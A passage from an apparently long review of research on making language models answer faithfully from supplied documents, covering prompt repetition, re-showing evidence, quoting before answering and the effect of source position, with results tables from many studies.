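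Results with images fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared several forms of repetition on nine open models. Repeating only the question raised the average score by 0.3 points, while repeating both the image and the question raised it by 0.8. The difference is small, and results with images may not hold for text. None of these studies compared repeating the question alone with repeating everything on the same set of documents, which would be needed to settle the matter for text.

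The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. Xu and colleagues raised ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.79% to 79.45% by repeating the question after the phrase "Read the question again:", but only to 78.09% by repeating it without the phrase. Shaier and colleagues' prompts contained no such instruction. But when Leviathan and colleagues added "Let me repeat that:" between the copies, the results were much like those of plain repetition for most tasks and models. The phrase may have mattered more for older models, or the 1.4-point difference on GSM8K may be partly chance.

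The two groups also used different standards of evidence. Xu and colleagues reported nearly all their gains without a significance test, so some of the smallest gains may be noise. Shaier and colleagues pooled results from tasks with little room for improvement, such as SQuAD, where GPT-4o-mini answered 99% of the questions correctly when each appeared only once.

### Repeating only the least predictable words

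Repeating a long text in full takes a lot of computation. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeating only the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict, on the theory that the surrounding text carries the least information about them. Each token's score is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model assigned to the token given everything before it. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 2% to "sixty" and 90% to "notice" in "The tenant must give sixty days' notice", their scores are 3.9 and 0.1 (using natural logarithms), so "sixty" is a much better candidate for repetition.

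Computing these scores exactly would require a full pass through the model. Widjaja and colleagues instead trained a small network, the gate, to predict the highest-scoring tokens from the model's intermediate representations. The model runs the prompt through some of its layers, the gate picks the top 15% of tokens, and the program adds them to the end of the prompt after the words "Pay attention to these key tokens:". The model then processes the extended prompt and answers. Each new model needs its own trained gate.

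The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model:

| Benchmark | One copy | Full repetition | Selected tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 79.8 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 76.6 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| MMLU | 62.5 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| MedQA | 47.5 | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| SciQ | 90.3 | 92.9 | 92.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 27.8 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| GSM8K | 84.2 | 87.3 | 85.5 |
| Average | 66.9 | 68.5 | 68.3 |

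Full repetition raised the average by 1.6 points, but it lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by 2.2 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Full repetition also lowered the MMLU score of Gemma 4-E4B, a Google model from 2026, from 74.0 to 72.9, but raised Llama 3.2-3B's from 54.1 to 54.8. Leviathan and colleagues had found no significant losses in seventy comparisons. Their models were mostly much larger, and they did not test MMLU itself, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, the drops make it risky to assume that a second copy never lowers accuracy.

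Adding selected tokens kept most of the average gain and avoided the loss on MMLU. Compared with full repetition, it used 59.4% as much memory for stored prompt tokens and 79.0% as much computation to read the prompt. It still used 19% more memory and 60% more computation than a single copy.

Widjaja and colleagues also tried adding random tokens from the prompt, or the most predictable ones, and both helped much less. Like the periods used by Leviathan and colleagues, these additions suggest that length alone does not produce the gain. In another variant, the program deleted what the model had stored for the first copy after the model had read both. The average fell to 64.4, below the score for a single copy. Although each token in the second copy can draw on the whole prompt, the model evidently still needed the first copy when it wrote the answer.

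Selecting isolated words could distort the meaning of a contract. From "Pets allowed except dogs", the gate might pick "Pets" and "dogs" and leave out "except". The full rule would still appear earlier in the context, but the words after "Pay attention" would misrepresent it. Widjaja and colleagues did not test for this distortion, but they did find that including more of the surrounding text helps. On ARC, Llama 3.2-3B scored 61.5% with the selected tokens alone, some of which were only fragments of words, 64.6% with whole words, and 66.0% when each selected word was included with the word on either side.

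### When the model restates the prompt itself

When Leviathan and colleagues asked their models to reason step by step before answering, the advantage of repeating the prompt nearly disappeared, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties in 28 comparisons. They suggest that the models were already doing the repetition themselves, because written reasoning often begins by restating part of the request.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for text in an independent test of Qwen2.5-32B on five benchmarks. Repeating the prompt raised the average score by 3.1 points when the model had to answer directly, but by only 0.7 when it could reason first. This pattern may also help explain the small gains Xu and colleagues measured on GPT-4o-mini, which was probably writing out its steps whether or not it was told to. It scored 93.4% on GSM8K without an instruction to think step by step and 92.9% with one.

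In *Echoes as Anchors* (ICLR 2026), Hao, Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect these restatements and found that three open reasoning models restated the problem at the start of 71% to 86% of their GSM8K solutions. For one of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, solutions that began with a restatement were correct 63.8% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the others. This difference doesn't show that restating helps, because the model may restate easier problems more often.

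Hao and colleagues ran an experiment on problems that the models had got wrong. They cut each failed solution off halfway and let the model continue, either directly or after the inserted phrase "now I need to look back at the question again:". With the phrase, accuracy rose from 15.85% to 26.22% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 21.34% to 29.27% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B-Base, which has no reasoning training, scored 10.56% with and without it.

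The phrase may have helped by bringing the problem back into the text, or simply by interrupting a failing line of reasoning. Hao and colleagues did not include a control phrase in this experiment, such as "Now I need to check my work", which might have worked as well. They came closer to such a control in a separate test on competition mathematics. Adding a reminder and the full question partway through a solution worked better than inserting generic words such as "So" and "Hmm", which suggests that the content of the question matters.

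They also trained models on two versions of the same worked solutions, one of which began by restating the question. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 94.2% on GSM8K after training with the restatements and 90.8% after training without them. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored lower with the restatements, 78.2% compared with 80.5%, under strict marking of the answer's format. Under looser marking, they made almost no difference to its score.

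All these tasks were mathematical, and nobody checked whether the restatements were accurate, though the later reasoning seems to depend on them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B directed more attention to the opening restatement in correct solutions than in wrong ones (13.7% against 10.4% in the last layer), while attention to the original question hardly differed. The model also assigned a higher probability to its reasoning when a restatement preceded it, and the increase was slightly larger when the final answer was wrong. If a model misquoted a clause at the start, the mistake could carry through to its answer.

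When a prompt includes an image, repeating the prompt helps even if the model can reason. Repeating the image and question raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-32B by 1.3 points when it answered directly and by 1.4 points when it could reason. The newer Qwen3.8-27B gained 2.2 to 2.9 points, depending on the level of reasoning effort. Zhang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning can restate a question in words but can't rebuild the model's representation of an image.

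### Newer models

The seven models that Leviathan and colleagues tested are now old. The best independent evidence on newer commercial models also comes from Zhang and colleagues, a university group, who tested three such models on twelve benchmarks with the image and question repeated. The average score rose by 1.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 1.1 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All three gains were statistically significant, but scores on some benchmarks fell. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 76.8 to 82.4 on mathematical problems with figures but fell from 85.3 to 84.5 on another set of visual mathematics problems.

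The broadest text-only test of newer models comes from orq.ai, a company that sells a platform for running and evaluating models. Akhmedova describes this replication in *Copy-Pasting Your Prompt Twice Makes LLMs Smarter*. It covered 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used six of the seven original benchmarks. Various forms of repetition produced significant gains in 100 of 170 comparisons and significant losses in 15. Thirteen of the losses were on models with reasoning switched on. On NameIndex, two copies of the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 46 points for models without reasoning and 10 points for models with it.

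These results point in the same direction as the academic ones, but the count of 100 gains should be treated with caution. NameIndex and MiddleMatch account for only 58 of the 170 comparisons, so at least 42 of the significant gains must have come from the other four benchmarks. But with plain repetition, the average scores on three of those four moved by about one point or less, and each run had only 100 questions. The padding test is also harder to interpret than the original. Akhmedova used random tokens instead of periods, and the average score on ARC fell from 87.7% to 72.3%. Random text may distract a model in ways that periods don't, so the drop doesn't show what neutral padding would do.

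### Which of these tests have a source?

A rise in accuracy is evidence about faithfulness only if the answer has to come from the supplied text. The benchmarks differ a great deal in this respect:

| Where the answer comes from | Benchmarks | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Only the supplied text | NameIndex, MiddleMatch | Large gains from full repetition |
| Mainly the supplied text, at much greater length | RULER | Gains of 0 to 2.3 points from full repetition |
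| A document or the model's memory | SQuAD, HotPotQA, Natural Questions | No consistent change from repeating the question |
| Facts in the prompt, plus calculation | GSM8K, MATH, date puzzles | Mostly small gains |
| Mainly the model's memory | ARC, OpenBookQA, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, SciQ | Gains and losses |

Accuracy most clearly measures faithfulness in NameIndex and MiddleMatch because the answer can only come from the text, as with the planted door code. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's gain on NameIndex shows that full repetition can greatly improve how well a model reports what a text contains. But the task mostly involves locating an item by its position, which people rarely need to do with a contract, and nothing in the model's memory conflicts with the list.

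RULER comes closer to real documents because it tests whether a model can find and combine information in long contexts. Widjaja and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5-3B on a sample of RULER. Repeating the full context raised accuracy from 77.7% to 79.2% at about 4,000 tokens and from 80.0% to 82.3% at 8,000, but left it at 72.3% at 16,000. They report no significance test, and gains this small could partly be chance. Repeating only selected tokens, this time 30% of them plus some of the surrounding words, did slightly better than full repetition at all three lengths.

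On OCRBench, where the source is an image and models are tested on reading the text in it, repetition changed the scores of the three commercial models by less than one point. GPT-5.4 mini gained 0.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.8 and Gemini 3 Flash lost 0.2.

The word problems are harder to classify. A model that misreads $80,000 as $18,000 has been unfaithful to the problem, and a second reading might prevent that, but a model that reads every figure correctly and then multiplies badly has only made an arithmetic error. The researchers scored only the final answer, which doesn't distinguish the two errors. Xu and colleagues did find that ChatGPT's explanations reused more of the question's wording after re-reading. This hints at closer attention to the source, but an explanation can reuse most of a problem's wording and still get the crucial number wrong.

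Gains on the science and exam questions provide no evidence of faithfulness, because these benchmarks don't include a source document. Akhmedova recommends repeating the whole prompt in RAG systems, including the retrieved documents, but none of the six benchmarks in that test contained a retrieved document.

Shaier and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions that come with documents. They also tested models without the documents, which shows how much the models could answer from memory. GPT-4o-mini answered 49% of the SQuAD questions correctly without the passage and 99% with it, so for about half the questions, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the passage.

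## Experiments that show passages of the source again

In the most direct tests of faithfulness, researchers show a model a passage that contradicts its memory, once or several times, and count how often its answer follows the passage. In the main experiment of this kind, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 followed a contradicting sentence much more often when it was repeated, and paraphrases worked better than exact copies. With a long document, the right passage must first be found, and if a model chooses it, the model's mistakes carry over into the answer.

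### Copies, paraphrases and added detail

Li and colleagues scored how firm a memory was by putting the model's matching answers to the seven wordings of a question into groups. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, memory strength is the sum of *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ over all groups. The maximum is 0, when all seven answers agree. The score is −0.41 when six agree and one differs, and −1.95 when all seven differ. Their category for the firmest memories runs from −0.25 to 0, so it contains only questions on which all seven answers agreed.

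They then produced evidence against the model's answer. If a model stated that the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* had 23 episodes, for example, ChatGPT wrote a sentence giving the number as 15. The models saw this sentence once, two or three times verbatim, or once with one or two paraphrases after it. Other versions added detail, such as the title and date of the first episode. The table shows how often, in per cent, the models chose the new answer over their original one or "uncertain" on Natural Questions:

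| Model | One sentence | Three exact copies | One sentence and two paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.8 | 93.2 | 96.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.9 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.9 | 76.1 | 83.3 |
| ChatGPT | 75.2 | 72.8 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4 | 48.0 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 56.4 | 88.2 | 93.1 |

Extra copies made a large difference to GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. GPT-4 gave its original answer half the time after one copy and 17% of the time after three, and most of that drop came with the second copy. Claude 3.5 almost never gave its original answer, but it chose "uncertain" 42% of the time after one copy and 12% after three, so repetition mostly replaced "uncertain" with the new answer. ChatGPT did no better with three copies than with one, and the two Llama 2 models had little room to improve.

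Paraphrases did better than exact copies on all six models. For GPT-4 the advantage was small with two sentences in total (79.7% versus 77.5%) and larger with three. The experiment can't show why. New wording may give the model more ways to connect the sentence with the question, or it may make one claim look like several independent ones. Apparent independence would be a poor reason to believe a document, since every paraphrase came from the same invented claim.

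Added detail helped GPT-4 much less than copies did. Three detailed sentences raised its rate from 49.2% to 58.6%, on a slightly smaller set of questions. ChatGPT showed the reverse pattern, and detail raised its rate from 75.7% to 84.2%. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that detail can persuade models. It set written passages against short database-style facts. Models that reasoned step by step often justified their choice by citing the more detailed text, even when it was misleading.

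Li and colleagues kept the evidence short so that a model couldn't fail simply by losing track of a long text. This makes the result clear but limits how far it applies to a thirty-page agreement. The evidence also contradicted what the models had learned, so a higher score meant greater faithfulness but often lower accuracy.

Rerunning this experiment on current models might show very little effect. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost always followed a false sentence after seeing it once. A second copy could therefore make a visible difference only in a harder set-up, such as a long document or a conversation in which the model has already given its own answer.

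### What a change of framing achieves

Repetition may help partly by making clear which source the model should follow, and a prompt can do that without repeating anything. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) altered passages from Natural Questions and tested GPT-3.5 only on questions it could answer from memory. One altered passage named Bosco instead of Lady Gaga as the half-time performer at the 2017 Super Bowl. The most effective rewording presented the passage as a statement by a man called Bob and asked who performed "in Bob's opinion".

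Zhou and colleagues calculated how many of the answers that matched either the passage or the model's memory matched memory. The share was 35.2% with an ordinary prompt, 11.0% with the Bob prompt, and 9.1% with the Bob prompt and an instruction to answer from the text. Adding worked examples whose passages contained false facts to this last prompt lowered the share to 3.0%. Worked examples with true passages raised the share under the ordinary prompt to 53.3%. In those examples memory and passage agree, so a model can imitate them without using the passage.

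In Li and colleagues' data, the same share for GPT-4 falls from 51% with one copy to 18% with three copies and 11% with paraphrases. The new framing reduced answers from memory by about three quarters, nearly as much as paraphrases did and more than exact copies did. The comparison is rough because the models and answer formats differ, but it suggests that the tenant should try asking "What notice period does the agreement set?" before pasting in clause 14 a second time. An experiment that combined the two methods would show whether a second copy still helps when the question names its source.

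When the source is wrong, framing that makes answers more faithful to it also makes them less accurate. *FutureBench* (2026) reports that models adopted more false answers from the same passage when they were told to treat it as primary.

The Bob prompt also helped where repetition can't, when the documents don't contain the answer. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 113 multiple-choice questions about recent news. With Bob and the added instruction, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "I don't know" on 87.8% of the unanswerable questions, up from 30.6%, and still got every answerable one right. Llama 2 7B improved only from 14.3% to 36.7%. Three worked examples brought it to 91.8%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 88.7% to 43.5%, so it was choosing "I don't know" far too often.

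### Finding the excerpt inside the model

Li and colleagues gave their models the exact sentence containing the evidence. With a real document, a system has to select that sentence first. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) used the model's own attention to select it. Extractive questions are those whose answer appears word for word in the text, such as the number of days in clause 14.

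A Transformer contains many attention heads, small units that determine how much a token draws on each earlier one. To find the heads that matter for answering from a passage, Basu and colleagues wrote 1,000 passages with a false but plausible answer, for instance that the Space Needle is in New York. They ran each model on each passage and on a corrupted version about something else, then copied the output of individual heads from the corrupted run into the normal one. If the probability of "New York" fell sharply, those heads had been carrying the answer from the passage. Replacing the output of about ten heads was enough to bring the average probability below 5%. For answers from memory, it took more than thirty.

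In each model, one of these heads concentrated its attention on the answer in the passage. Their method, AttnAttrib, uses that head to find the stretch of the source that gets the most attention for each token of the model's answer. It ranks these stretches and adds the top few to the prompt, and the model answers again. On Natural Questions, HotPotQA and NQ-Swap, this raised the accuracy of Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B by up to 9%. NQ-Swap is the most direct test of faithfulness because its passages contain altered answers.

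The idea works only if the head attends to the right place even when the model's answer doesn't follow the passage. Basu and colleagues found that it did, but in an unusual test. To make the models answer from memory, they had replaced the answer in the passage with a dash, as in "Beats Music was acquired by —", so the passage offered no believable alternative. When they multiplied the strongest attention to the passage by ten in three layers, the models answered with the dash in 92% of cases. This shows that attention can strongly steer an answer, but the test is quite different from one where a contract gives sixty days and the model would answer thirty from memory.

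It is also unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right excerpt. Basu and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary prompt and with a technique that favours words the document makes more likely, but not with adding a randomly chosen sentence or repeating the whole passage. Widjaja and colleagues found that repeating selected tokens helped much more than repeating random ones, so the choice probably matters in Basu and colleagues' method too.

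The head is less reliable at finding the supporting text when the answer isn't a short phrase in one place. On yes-or-no comparisons, it scored 0.14 out of 1, and 0.48 when the model had to include supporting words in its answer. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so users of ChatGPT or Claude can't apply it.

### Asking the model for pages first

In *Can't Remember Details in Long Documents?*, Agrawal, Gao and Gajek (2024) combined two prompting techniques, starting from an ordinary prompt that already gave the question before and after the document. The first technique repeated the instructions and question inside the document every 10,000 tokens. The second asked the model for the five most relevant pages, then put only those pages into a new prompt with the question.

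The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over four sets of questions with documents of 80,000 tokens:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Instructions repeated | Pages retrieved first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 77.9 |
| Claude 2.1 | 55.3 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

One of the four sets used medical abstracts from 2024, too new to be in either model's training data, so accuracy on that set is a fair measure of faithfulness. GPT-4 Turbo's score there rose from 66.0% to 95.1% with both methods.

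The reminders seem to work by bringing the question closer to the relevant page. In documents of 40,000 tokens, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 68.3% with the ordinary prompt and 78.5% with reminders throughout the document. It averaged 68.8% with all the reminders at the beginning, so repetition alone barely helped. This may be why Shaier and colleagues saw no benefit from extra copies of the question, since they placed them all after the document. A single reminder just before each relevant page did best on average, at 80.8%, but a reminder in that position also marks the page as important.

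The set-up somewhat favoured the reminders because, in three of the four sets, Agrawal and colleagues placed the answers at multiples of 10,000 tokens, exactly where the reminders were. But with reminders every 20,000 tokens, which were near only about half of those answers, the average score was still 76.3%.

Retrieving pages shows the model the relevant text again but also removes everything else, and the results don't separate the two effects. They do show that finding the page is easier for the model than answering from the whole document. On the medical abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo named the right page 94.8% of the time but answered only 68.4% of the questions correctly when asked for the answer alone. Asking for the page number along with the answer raised correct answers to 82.0%.

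Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, used a similar division of labour with newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini. The model reads paragraphs one at a time and keeps notes on what it has concluded and what it still needs, while a program stores an exact copy of every sentence it reads. At the end, a fresh call to the same model receives only the question and the stored sentences. In one example, the model had read that Eleanor de Bohun was Humphrey's mother and that Mary de Bohun was Eleanor's sister, but it proposed the wrong person as his aunt. In the fresh call, it correctly named Mary.

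Across three sets of questions that require combining facts, this raised the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones by 8.3 to 32.8 points over a simpler agent. Showing the text again does not explain all of this gain, because the notes also changed which paragraphs the model read, and the simpler agent had to both read and answer within six steps. Still, the example suggests that a second look at the source can help most when the model's earlier conclusions are no longer in its context.

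### Quoting before answering

A model can also repeat the evidence by copying it into its answer. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested three prompts that tell the model to build its answer largely from copied source text. The strictest tells it to select relevant sentences and put them in order. Another lets it add short transitions, and the third has it revise a draft until the draft contains enough copied text and still reads well.

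On two automatic measures of faithfulness, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 74.6 out of 100 when it wrote normally with citations, 91.0 with the strictest prompt and 88.9 with the revising prompt. The strictest prompt made the text less fluent, while the revising prompt made it slightly more fluent. These scores need some care because a copied sentence almost always counts as supported, even if it answers a different question.

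Long and colleagues' training experiment avoids this problem because it scored the final choice of answer. They used 365 questions to train small models to prefer answers with a lot of copied text. After training, Llama-3.1-8B chose the passage's answer 92.6% of the time when the passage contradicted common knowledge, compared with 68.1% for the best alternative they tested on that model. Accuracy also rose on unaltered passages. Inside the model, representations of remembered knowledge changed, while those of the supplied text hardly did. Long and colleagues concluded that training had mainly reduced the model's reliance on remembered knowledge. Prompting a model to quote may not have the same effect.

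In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of copying the question with that of selecting its key facts. Their prompt has the model rewrite the question with tags around the key facts, then tag the same facts in its answer. Over 17 benchmarks, two models averaged 85.4% accuracy with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 85.9% when they first restated the question and 87.2% with the tags. Selecting the facts seems to add more than copying the question, although the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. When the researchers scrambled the tags in the worked examples, accuracy fell by 2.1 points but stayed above ordinary reasoning. Most of these tasks were arithmetic or logic puzzles, and on two sets of reading-comprehension questions the average gain was only about one point.

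*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that an earlier quoting method often produced "quotes" that didn't appear in the source. Its own method restricts what the model can write inside a quote, and 98.1% to 100% of its quotes were exact. Choosing the right words to quote is harder. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), models usually identified the right documents but often missed the exact passage. Methods that were better at locating passages chose ones that fitted the claims less well.

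### When the excerpt is wrong or incomplete

Suppose clause 14 of a tenancy agreement sets a period of sixty days, and clause 30 reduces it to thirty during the first six months. A model that retrieves only clause 14 will give a new tenant the wrong answer, "sixty days". A judge that sees only the same excerpt will rate that answer fully faithful, even though it contradicts the agreement. Repeating clause 14 in other words would make the wrong answer even more likely.

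*DocTrace* (2026) shows how much accuracy depends on selecting the right pages. Its system chooses pages from long illustrated documents and then answers questions from them. It was right about 62% of the time when it had found all the necessary pages, 26.7% when it had found some and 11.2% when it had found none. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because questions with hard-to-find evidence may also be harder to answer. Errors also increase when an answer combines many excerpts. In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026), models had to calculate averages across scientific papers. On one type of question, they failed more than 60% of the time because leaving out a single paper changed the result.

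If the excerpt omits a relevant passage, the model can recover only if that passage is elsewhere in the context. Basu and colleagues add the excerpt to a prompt that still contains the whole source, so the model can in principle still use clause 30. Agrawal and colleagues' second prompt contains only the chosen pages, and Diehl and Lim acknowledge that their final call can't use a paragraph the model never read. This loss may explain why retrieving pages first lowered Claude 2.1's accuracy on Natural Questions from 44.4% to 42.2%. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that five pages were too few for documents with many partly relevant pages.

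Exact copying avoids errors from rewording, but a sentence such as "This period is halved in such cases" is useless without the sentences before it. Rewriting it to stand alone fixes this but can change the meaning. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) measured this trade-off on excerpts from fact-checking articles. Qwen3-14B made hardly any changes, and its excerpts scored 0.91 on an automatic test of whether the original supported them. The much larger Qwen3-235B rewrote more and scored 0.76, but its excerpts worked well for finding and checking claims later. Li and colleagues found that paraphrases are more persuasive, but this may also be true of a paraphrase that changes the source's meaning. Their experiment avoided this risk by automatically checking that each sentence still meant the same.

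A safer compromise is to copy more of the source, still word for word. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers only with extracts, and returns nothing for documents without relevant text. One of its prompts includes an instruction to extract the preceding sentences that introduce the relevant one. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a program confirms that each excerpt appears word for word in the document, and a judge model then decides whether the excerpts together support the claim. If either test fails, the model has to try again. These tests would catch an invented quote and probably an irrelevant clause, but not the omission of clause 30, because clause 14 alone supports "sixty days".

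Measured error rates for selection can be too high or too low. Many benchmarks accept only one passage as correct, although documents often state the same fact several times. When *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) also accepted equivalent passages, GPT-4.1's score for choosing evidence rose from 0.736 to 0.790. Errors can also be missed when a system answers correctly despite a failed selection. In one example from *PageRecall* (2026), the system sometimes correctly answered a question about an equation even though the equation was missing from the extracted text.

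People who check answers may not catch these errors. Nguyen and colleagues gave 63 students up to two minutes to judge each answer, with the key facts highlighted for only some students. Highlights raised the share of correct answers that students recognised from 78.8% to 84.5%, but lowered the share of wrong answers they caught from 72.2% to 54.8%. Students with highlights also decided faster, in 47 seconds on average instead of 62.

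## Experiments on the position and order of sources

Reordering passages without adding or removing any isolates the effect of position. In 2023, moving the one useful passage from the start of a prompt to the middle lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 20 points. In a similar but easier test in 2026, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by about 2 points. Far fewer researchers have measured how order affects faithfulness, and in the main study that did, the best place for the key documents differed from one collection to another. Putting the most relevant passages in the positions a model uses best helps little when the passages come from a real search. Keeping excerpts from one long document in their original order helps more.

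### One useful passage among twenty

In *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors that a search program had rated as relevant. The researchers varied the position of the passage with the answer.

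The table shows accuracy in per cent with 20 passages, and the accuracy of the same models with no passages at all:

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 |

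GPT-3.5's scores form the U-shaped curve the paper is known for. The model did worse with the useful passage in tenth place than with no passages at all, presumably because the distractors misled it on questions it could have answered from memory. Claude 1.3's scores varied by only 4.2 points, so even in 2023 the size of the position effect depended heavily on the model.

These scores say little about faithfulness, because GPT-3.5 knew more than half of the answers already.

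Liu and colleagues tested whether the models were treating the order of the search results as a ranking by relevance. When they shuffled the distractors and told the models the order was random, the curve flattened slightly but kept its shape. They also replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, which makes the useful passage much easier to recognise. Accuracy rose, but the models still did worse when the useful passage was in the middle.

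They also tested whether repeating the question helps, by placing it both before and after the passages instead of only after them. They tried this on the document questions and on a lookup task, in which the model receives up to 300 pairs of long random strings and has to return the partner of one of them. On the lookup task, a long-context version of GPT-3.5 got only 45.6% right when the question came only at the end and the pair was in the worst position. With the question in both places, it got all of them right, and the other models came close. Repeating the question made almost no difference on the document questions, helping slightly when the useful passage came first and hurting slightly when it came later.

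Putting the question first helps more in the lookup task, probably because a model that already has the string can recognise its match on reaching it. In the other task, a question such as who won the first Nobel Prize in physics fits many of the twenty passages, because the search program chose them for that question. Having the question early therefore isn't enough to identify the passage that contains the answer. Similarly, a tenant who asks what clause 22 contains may gain more from putting the question first than one who asks how much notice to give.

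### How large the effect is now

In much longer contexts, the advantage of putting useful text at the start disappears. *HELMET* (2024) describes tests with up to 128,000 tokens, in which models mostly did best when the useful text was near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with it in the middle than at the start. For a long document, the advice to put important material "at the beginning or the end" therefore holds better for the end.

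Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the twenty-passage design with eight newer models in four languages. They used 500 questions per language and placed the useful passage in the same five positions. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and the worst position, for five of the models with reasoning mode off:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
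|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-5.2's gap in English is about ten questions out of 500. Some of that may be chance, since the best of five scores is always at least a little above the worst. Most models have larger gaps in other languages, though GPT-5.2's smallest gap is in Arabic.

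Li, Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. The smallest model is more biased than the rest, but among the others, bias is only weakly related to size. DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, has an average bias of 4.1 points across the four languages, the same as Qwen3-8B.

The fall from 22 points for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for GPT-5.2 also overstates the progress, because the newer test is easier. Its distractors are random passages from the same dataset, while Liu and colleagues used the most relevant passages the search program could find.

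Memory can also hide position bias. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions from memory and overlooks the useful passage 10% of the time when it is in the middle. Overlooking it only matters for the other 20% of questions, so accuracy drops by 2 points. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of this kind. In their three smaller models, position mattered most on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things, where the models could answer only 20% to 31% from memory. Li, Li and colleagues drew their passages from MLQA, a public question-answering dataset, and did not report how many questions the models could answer without a passage. GPT-5.2's use of passages may therefore depend more on their position than its accuracy suggests.

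Reasoning mode nearly eliminated the effect of source position for the two DeepSeek models tested. Li, Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered better with reasoning. Without reasoning, the model had failed to weigh conflicting information in the passages on 25 of them and had missed the most relevant passage on 18. There was no clear explanation for the other 22. In experiments by Leviathan and colleagues, repeating the prompt helped little when models used reasoning, so reasoning and repetition probably correct some of the same errors.

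Even where position still matters, a badly placed source is now usually better than none. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), a study of models that check claims against evidence, Qwen3-32B did better on average with the evidence than without it at every position tested, in contexts of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The same was not true of GPT-3.5 in 2023.

Results are worse when the task itself is in the middle of the context. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested models on school maths problems placed within other text, about 8,000 tokens in all. With the problem in the middle, one Qwen model solved 4%, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and Kimi k2.5 40%. Adding a second copy of the problem in the middle raised Kimi k2.5 to 92% and MiMo-v2-Flash to 70%, but left the Qwen model at 4%. Adding the second copy at the end instead brought all nine models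 to within 4 percentage points of their scores with the problem only at the end.

This comparison isolates the effect of position, because the number of copies is the same and only the place of the second one differs. For Qwen, the whole gain came from position. For Kimi k2.5, a second copy recovered most of the loss even when it wasn't at the end of the context. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models with a measurable drop stayed 10 and 12 points below their end-position scores even with a copy at the end. Each condition had only 50 problems, and a model that failed may have read the problem correctly but not recognised it as the one to solve, a difficulty that doesn't arise with a clause in an agreement.

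### Position and the faithfulness of summaries

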